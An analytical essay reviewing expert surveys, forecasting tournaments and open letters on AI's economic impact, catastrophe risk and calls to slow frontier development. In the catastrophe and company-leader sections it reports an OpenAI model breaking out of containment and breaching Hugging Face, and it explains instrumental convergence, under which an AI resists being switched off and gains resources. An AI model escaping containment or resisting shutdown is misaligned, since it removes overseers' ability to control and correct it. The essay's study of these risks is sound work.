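This result is less decisive than it looks, because disagreement about how likely each scenario is counts for little if everyone expects similar growth in all of them. In the first example, the contribution of 0.16 equals the variance of Anna's and Ben's probabilities (0.2² = 0.04) multiplied by the square of the difference in growth between the scenarios (2² = 4). The economists in the survey expected rapid progress to raise growth by only about one percentage point compared with the other scenarios. If they had expected ten points, the same disagreement about probabilities would have contributed a hundred times as much, and the 0.3 would become 30,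 well above the 16.1 for effects, though disagreement about effects would probably grow too. The calculation therefore describes people who mostly expect modest effects. It can't explain why they differ from people who expect explosive growth, and the survey may have included few of those.

The scenarios also blur the distinction. In the rapid scenario, one person may imagine AI that barely fits the description, and another may imagine AI far beyond it. Their forecasts would then differ because they imagined different AI capabilities, but the method would count this as a disagreement about AI's effects. Karger and colleagues think this happened only to a limited extent, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, imagining faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics than described.

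A survey by Anthropic gives some support to Cunningham. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of American adults with those of the company's staff. 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups therefore seem to reason similarly about AI's effect on jobs, despite very different expectations of what AI will be able to do.

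The growth figures from the survey are harder to interpret. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that Anthropic surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August 2026, then ran each person's answers through the economic model behind its online tool, *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. The median adult's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Because everyone's answers went through the same model, these figures can only partly reflect disagreement about how an economy turns AI into growth, through the questions on adoption and on finding new work.

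Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap between the two growth figures. These beliefs are partly about AI and partly about its effects. Sacher and colleagues report that, among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of other adults said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI. Anthropic's staff may be better at using AI, have more work that suits it, or be too enthusiastic about their own product. Only greater skill or more suitable work would be a reason to trust their forecasts, and only greater skill would suggest that other workers will catch up.

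The public's 5.4% is also more than twice the 2.4% that members of the public forecast for 2025–2029 when Karger and colleagues asked them directly. The 5.4% is for a single year at the end of the decade, which should show more growth than a five-year average, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. People may not work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or they may expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

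Both sides of the dispute could be right about different people. Cunningham's account fits the gap between AI companies and everyone else, while economists seem to disagree among themselves more about what capable AI would do. AI's recent progress in software and mathematics should narrow that gap, but it gives economists little reason to agree with each other.

### Which policies they support

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies, each with a stated cost and source of money. Retraining would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for two years. The basic income would pay every adult $1,000 a month from a 15% value-added tax. The job guarantee would offer anyone a federal job at $15 an hour or more. Support for five of the six was:

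| | Economists | AI experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 71.8% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% | 34.6% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 34.6% | 57.1% |

The sixth was a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend 0.4% of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure.

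Economists considered more than their forecasts when deciding which policies to support. They expected the job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any other policy, but liked it least. They expected better unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or participation, but most supported it, some because they thought it would keep society stable. The public is four times as likely as economists to want a job guarantee, although both expect nearly the same growth and participation. Forecasts of AI will not settle this disagreement, which seems to be about what governments should do and can do well.

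The survey measured support for policies in general, not under a particular scenario, so the preference for retraining mostly reflects a future in which the economy changes little. Several economists doubted that retraining programmes could keep up if AI advanced faster than people could retrain. In that scenario, the median economist expected retraining to bring one more adult in a hundred into the labour force by 2030, which would offset less than a third of the fall in participation from today's level.

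Economists favoured retraining most but gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. Many respondents thought rapid AI progress would make large safety-net policies more likely. Some argued that governments would not act soon because AI had not yet caused enough disruption, which would mean that help for workers will tend to arrive after the job losses.

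## Which harms experts worry about and how likely they think catastrophe is

Surveys seem to contradict each other about how seriously AI researchers take the risk of catastrophe. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, about 3% named a threat to human existence, while far more named malicious use, misinformation or lost jobs. Yet Grace and colleagues found that the median researcher gave AI a 5% or 10% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad, depending on the question. If researchers think the risk is that high, one would expect more of them to name it as their main worry.

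### What researchers name unprompted

The UCL team ran its survey in summer 2024. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, say they wanted to know whether the public debate, which a few powerful voices dominate, reflects what researchers in general think. Of the 4,260 people who took part, 3,718 answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes reading the answers and sorting them by hand into 50 categories, including these:

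| Worry | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, but it would rank higher if Karanam had not counted "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" separately, since they often express related fears. Together with existential risk they come to 12%, more than malicious use. The true share is probably a little lower, because some answers fell into several categories (the percentages add up to about 137%). Karanam also combined related categories and found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However one groups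 the answers, most researchers named something other than advanced AI escaping human control.

Some of the most common answers could still refer to catastrophes. Few people who mentioned misuse gave a specific example, so "bad actors" might mean fraudsters with cloned voices or terrorists with an engineered virus. The answers also predate reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

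### How one person can give both answers

A researcher might think that AI is already spreading misinformation, that there is a 50% chance of large job losses, and that there is a 5% chance of AI eventually wiping out humanity. They might well name misinformation as their greatest worry, because it is happening now, but would still say 5% if asked for the chance of extinction. If every researcher ranked extinction second and wrote down only their greatest worry, UCL's figure for existential risk would be zero.

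Other surveys show that people do combine such views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers and engineers whether they agreed with nine statements. Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

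In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 AI specialists rated the severity of 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. This may be partly because panelists rated severity only for risks they knew well but chose their top concerns from the full list.

This doesn't fully resolve the puzzle. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who ranked harms by expected deaths would put extinction far ahead of misinformation. Either people don't decide what to worry about this way, or many of those who say 5% don't firmly believe it. UCL's result therefore slightly supports the suspicion that some researchers give the number only because they are asked for it.

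Karanam calls the result a "clear corrective" to media hype about existential risk. It does refute the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it can't show that they consider extinction unlikely, because the question wasn't about probability. Karanam accepts that the answers are valuable as a record of what researchers worry about rather than as predictions. Asking for probabilities shows how likely people say a disaster is, but not whether they would have thought of it themselves.

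### Estimates of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most thorough attempt to get considered probabilities in 2022, with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing, and could win money for persuading others. Several groups have since answered similar questions, but about different events:

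| Who answered | Event | By | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | The same | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% |
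| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2050 | 70% |
| MIT's panel, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

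All the estimates are medians except MIT's. They depend at least as much on which event people were asked about as on who answered. In 2022, superforecasters thought AI was between five and six times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to kill nearly everyone. Several teams argued that an AI would find it extremely hard to reach people in remote places and would have little reason to try, and that armed forces would fight back. Others replied that an AI could release an engineered pathogen, or that militaries might give it control of weapons they didn't understand.

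Experts and superforecasters also disagree less, in relative terms, about smaller disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the tournament's figures for all causes together. Experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters at 1%, but for the death of a tenth of humanity the figures were 20% and 9%. Superforecasters gave the higher probability for LEAP's much smaller event. So superforecasters do expect AI to cause serious harm, but they doubt that the harm would become extreme.

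### What LEAP's panel expects

LEAP's round on major risks ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It used scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress by 2030, much like those in the panel's first round. The median expert's chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity was:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

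Optimists and pessimists both argued that rapid AI progress is more dangerous than slow progress because it would give governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and frighten governments into protecting people. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of a larger catastrophe this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one.

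Forecasters thought the smaller event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, would most likely come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They also forecast harms not measured in deaths. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and experts expected that figure to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

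### MIT's panel and the $100 billion threshold

The MIT study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, panelists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, assuming governments and companies took no additional measures.

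These numbers are high partly because the panel's threshold for a catastrophe was low. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a 20% risk, within five years, of AI acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons or doing harm that "could kill millions". But a loss of $100 billion also counted as a catastrophe, even if nobody died, as did severe damage to democracy or privacy. LEAP's forecasts for cybercrime in the slow scenario imply total reported losses of roughly $170 billion in the United States alone from 2026 to 2030. AI would cause only part of that, but a panelist who added up losses over several years could expect a "catastrophe" without expecting any deaths.

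Even with this threshold, the MIT panel's estimates look high next to LEAP's. LEAP's experts gave their smaller event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. MIT's panel gave a 21.5% chance by 2030 to catastrophic harm from a single type of risk, with the same financial threshold but a much higher threshold for deaths. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because one comes from medians and the other is a mean, and only MIT's panel counted harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. But MIT's specialists were probably also more pessimistic than LEAP's experts, or applied the scale loosely.

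The panel's estimates are more useful for comparing risks, and for asking whether policy could reduce them. Panelists rated each risk again on the assumption that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to address it:

| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
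| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Arguments for AI policy usually assume that policy can change the outcome, and here specialists estimated by how much. They expected sensible measures to remove between two-fifths and three-fifths of each of these risks. But the description named no particular measures, so each panelist imagined their own, and nobody asked how well any specific law would work. The results therefore show that the specialists have confidence in policy, but not which policies justify it. The risks also shouldn't be added up, because they overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both of the first two.

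### The safety leaders

The highest estimates come from people who work on these risks. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. Half the answers were between 14% and 50%. The lowest was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in general for a similar question.

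Respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought the future might still be good if that happened. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences continued to shape it. The 25% and the tournament's 3% are therefore not estimates of the same thing.

In this group, 73% wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by establishing a permanent authoritarian state. On average they favoured slightly less effort on preventing AI takeover, although those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. They were judging where extra work would help most, given what others already do, so wanting less work on a risk doesn't mean they thought it was small.

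### Who takes part

People who already worry about existential risk are more likely to spend time forecasting it. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as a major danger. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained were those willing to spend months on the subject.

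Some members of MIT's panel had put themselves forward, and members rated only risks within their own expertise. A specialist in AI-designed weapons may know more about them than anyone else, but probably chose that field because the danger seemed serious. This kind of selection makes agreement among 59 safety leaders weak evidence for anyone who doubts the reasoning that led them into the field. Their estimates could still be right, since they may have joined the field because they examined the evidence and found it alarming.

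### Familiarity with the arguments

Field tested whether researchers who dismiss the risk are unfamiliar with the arguments for it. About 10% of the 1,090 people who received the survey replied. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, and around one in ten worked on AI safety. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and gain resources, because both would help it achieve that goal.

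People who knew the safety literature tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one explains only about 5% of the variation in the other. The few safety researchers in the sample knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else, which could account for part of the correlation. Causation could also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety.

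Field's survey included a small experiment testing whether reading a warning changes people's opinions. Each participant read a randomly chosen text, either one of three warnings about technology (by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner) or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. Only 87 participants reached the experiment, too few to detect a small effect, and reading a short passage is a poor substitute for knowing a field. Still, if ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, a good summary by Russell should have changed more minds.

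Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate in the tournament also did little to change either side's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They support this with their finding that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. However, the same pattern would appear if people agreed about the next few years of AI and sincerely disagreed about what happens once it surpasses humans.

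### Different pictures of advanced AI

Field found that researchers' beliefs cluster into two views. Some see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and they think warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. Others see advanced AI as more like an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself and may resist control. Researchers who hold the first view have little reason to fear that AI itself will act against people, however capable it becomes. Field also found that 42% of respondents agreed that AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. Respondents answered before AI's rapid progress in 2026, so fewer might agree today.

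Differing views on when AGI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement between the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. These figures are rough, since only about two dozen AI experts answered and the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause. But they suggest that most of the disagreement is about what AGI would do and how well people would respond.

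The institute then brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out why they disagreed. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says the concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent dozens of hours on the project and came to understand each other's arguments well, but hardly changed their estimates. Both groups thought it very likely (88% and 90%) that AI would surpass human thinking in nearly all economically useful areas by 2100.

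The two groups agreed surprisingly well about the distant future. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, of AI causing extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the death of half of humanity together with a large fall in wellbeing. Spread evenly over the period, the sceptics' 30% would imply a chance of about 2.3% by 2100. Their 0.1% therefore means they expected the danger to come much later, or mostly in forms short of extinction. Karger thinks the two groups also differ in their general outlook, such as how fragile or resilient they think the world is. The tournament offers some support for this, because people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease.

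New evidence before 2030 may not resolve much of the disagreement. The participants looked for events that would change their minds, and expected the most informative ones to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. One such event would be an independent evaluator such as METR finding that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. In July 2026, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. That is closer to such a finding than the sceptics' 1% forecast would suggest, although the finding would also require an AI that can replicate and sustain itself.

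### Whose forecasts have been more accurate

By mid-2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
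| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI, but superforecasters underestimated it more. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Treating them as independent would make them about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which overstates the experts' advantage.

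Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but not on other subjects. Both groups expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect more from new technology in general, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

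People who forecast these questions well gave about the same estimates of existential risk as people who forecast them badly. But this was a weak test. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued, so most participants did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change.

The organisers also tried to reward good judgement about events too distant to check, by paying participants for accurately predicting each other's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk, but superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. So neither measure gives a good reason to favour 0.38% over 3%, or the reverse. The errors about the speed of AI progress give superforecasters a reason to raise their estimate, though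 by their own answers even AGI by 2070 would bring it only to about 1%.

The two groups disagreed much less about priorities than about probabilities. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Yet when participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. At the end of the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they divided $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on any of these risks. They apparently thought that reducing AI risk deserved less total funding than reducing nuclear risk, but was more underfunded.

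## Public statements and what a signature shows

Joint statements and open letters get more attention than surveys, and they bear more directly on policy because their signers are asking for something. They are also harder to interpret. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2023, it reported how many people it had contacted, how many had answered and how much they disagreed. The organisers of a statement publish only the names of people who chose to sign, and nobody counts those who declined or never saw it.

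A public statement shows the minimum number of people who hold a view, but not their share of the field or whether they are right. If 1,000 of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts wrote to signed a statement, all 20,000 might agree with it, or only the 1,000 who signed. A statement does show that the view is respectable. Once enough eminent people have signed, critics can no longer dismiss the view as fringe, and others can express it at less risk to their reputations.

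The wording of a public statement matters as much as who signed it. Every specific claim gives someone a reason not to sign, so organisers who want many signatures leave out claims that potential signatories disagree about.

### "We Must Act Now"

The broadest recent example is a statement announced on 13 July in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed by then, including 16 Nobel laureates, and Axios (2026) counted nearly 2,000 signers two days later. The signers ranged from Paul Krugman on the political left to Niall Ferguson on the right, and included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

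The statement has four sentences:

1. Within a decade, AI may gain enormously in power.
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.
3. It could bring risks, including large-scale job losses, and opportunities, such as much higher living standards.
4. Those who study the economy, make policy or run technology companies need to start at once, both on working out how transformative AI would affect the economy and on creating institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

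The first three sentences are only about what may or could happen, so an economist who gives such a transformation a 5% chance can sign them as honestly as one who gives it 80%. Daron Acemoglu, who estimated AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, signed the same text as Korinek, whose extreme scenario reaches 15.4%. A month earlier, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), half of 16 leading economists had told the Wall Street Journal they expected AI to cause no net change in jobs. They could have signed too, since someone who expects no net change can still think large losses are possible.

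The fourth sentence commits signers to more, but they interpret it differently. Acemoglu wants to redirect AI because he considers the pursuit of AGI "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". OpenAI's chief economist presumably doesn't want that kind of redirection, since OpenAI is trying to build AGI. Korinek is concerned about speed, because societies had decades to adapt to earlier technologies and may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Agrawal wants to redesign political and economic systems so that the gains don't end up with a few people. Cunningham, who compared the situation to "driving in the fog", mainly wants a clearer view of what is happening. If these five proposed legislation, some of their proposals would probably conflict.

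The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy* reports that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun also signed. They shared computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks, but have argued publicly for years about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Bengio thinks the danger is serious, while LeCun has ridiculed the idea. The statement mentions jobs and living standards but not extinction or loss of control, so both could sign without changing their views. Bengio said he signed because people should make "collective, democratic choices" about AI and not leave them to the market, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

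Some signatures are more informative than others. About fifty living people hold the Nobel prize in economics, so 16 laureates would be nearly a third of them if all 16 are economists. The 200 names show support from a much smaller share of the whole profession, although laureates may not think like other economists. A sceptic's signature is also more informative than a long-standing believer's. Acemoglu and his fellow laureate Simon Johnson had played down fears about AI and jobs. Acemoglu still doubts that AI will move as fast as its promoters expect, but recent advances have made him more worried about disruption.

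We can learn little from a missing name. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, did not sign. A week earlier, he had complained that five measures of how exposed a job is to AI give conflicting results, especially for the jobs people consider most at risk (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*). Many of the signers would agree with him on this.

John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, by contrast, rejected the statement. He objected to telling policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and thought that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Korinek answers that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Both could be right about different measures. Collecting better data on employment now can hardly do the damage Cochrane fears, while rules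 about which kinds of AI companies may develop could. The statement names no policy, so a signature doesn't show which kind of measure the signer supports. The priority claim depends on the premises that AI's effects may be very large and that governments know how to improve them, and the statement is much better evidence for the first than for the second.

### What other statements ask for

Other statements since 2023 contain more specific requests. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about extinction. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The newest appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*,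 comes from employees of AI companies.

| Date | Claim | Request | Signers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | AI companies are in a race that nobody can control | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Over 30,000, including Bengio and Elon Musk |
| May 2023 | AI poses a risk of extinction | Make reducing the risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds, including Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
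| October 2025 | Superintelligence could disempower people or drive them extinct | Prohibit it until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support | Over 100,000, including Bengio |
| 13 July 2026 | AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did | Study the economics and build institutions | Over 200 at first, nearly 2,000 within two days |
| 28 July 2026 | Society may need more time to deal with AI's risks | Develop ways to slow AI development if necessary | 1,134 on the first day, all at AI companies |

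The May 2023 statement comes closest to the priority claim, because it is the only one that places AI beside other policy areas. It groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war but doesn't rank the three or give a probability of extinction, so people who put the chance at 1% or at 50% could sign it. It also leaves open what governments should do, so the heads of the three companies could sign it and carry on building more powerful models. None of them signed the 2025 call for a prohibition, which would have stopped work their companies were planning.

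Employees of those companies did sign *Pacing the Frontier*, but it asks for much less than a prohibition. The letter says that society "may need the option to buy time" to address risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. A person who thinks AI is progressing at the right speed can still want that option. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company and expected that the world would need to pace AI's progress "at some point in the future."

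SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies among the letter's signers. These staff know unreleased systems better than any outsider, and some are senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But most of their colleagues did not sign. Willison (2026) gives the total number of signers as 1,324 in early August. That month 1,334 people answered Anthropic's survey of its own employees, so Anthropic alone employs more people than signed the letter across the whole industry. Many of those who did not sign may never have seen the letter, or may have worried about signing something their employer would read.

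### Calls from company leaders

Company leaders went further in the autumn. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind about speed because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had made progress much faster since the summer, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thought even one or two extra years for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

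Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

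On 30 November the leaders made a second round of appeals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
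- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one.
- The government could block the training or release of a model that presents an unacceptable risk.

Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards work before passing each limit. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation".

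These appeals had little effect on legislation. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

Some people who share the leaders' fears think their proposals are too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports most of Amodei's list but wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, though it calls this figure highly uncertain. If making superintelligence safe takes many years, as Lifland believes, no American law can provide enough time by itself, because the United States is not that far ahead of China.

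### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself instead of the public. Sacks argues that because compliance has fixed costs, rules that apply equally to all companies would protect large ones from small ones. If audits and risk assessments cost $10 million a year, a company that earns $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one that earns $20 million would spend half.

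How much this matters depends on whom the law covers. Sacks himself wrote in October that some ideas in a bill Anthropic had drafted "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) explains that he objected to the bill's threshold, which covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller companies over time. If costs fell by 22% a year, the rate Aghion and Bunel assumed, a training run that costs $30 million today would cost $2.5 million in ten years. This is a good objection, but lawmakers could meet it by raising the threshold regularly or exempting companies below a certain size. Exemptions carry a risk, though, because users can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

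The suspicion of self-interest goes beyond compliance costs. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help the leader stay ahead. The second essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Amodei has also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Whatever its effect on safety, the crackdown would protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

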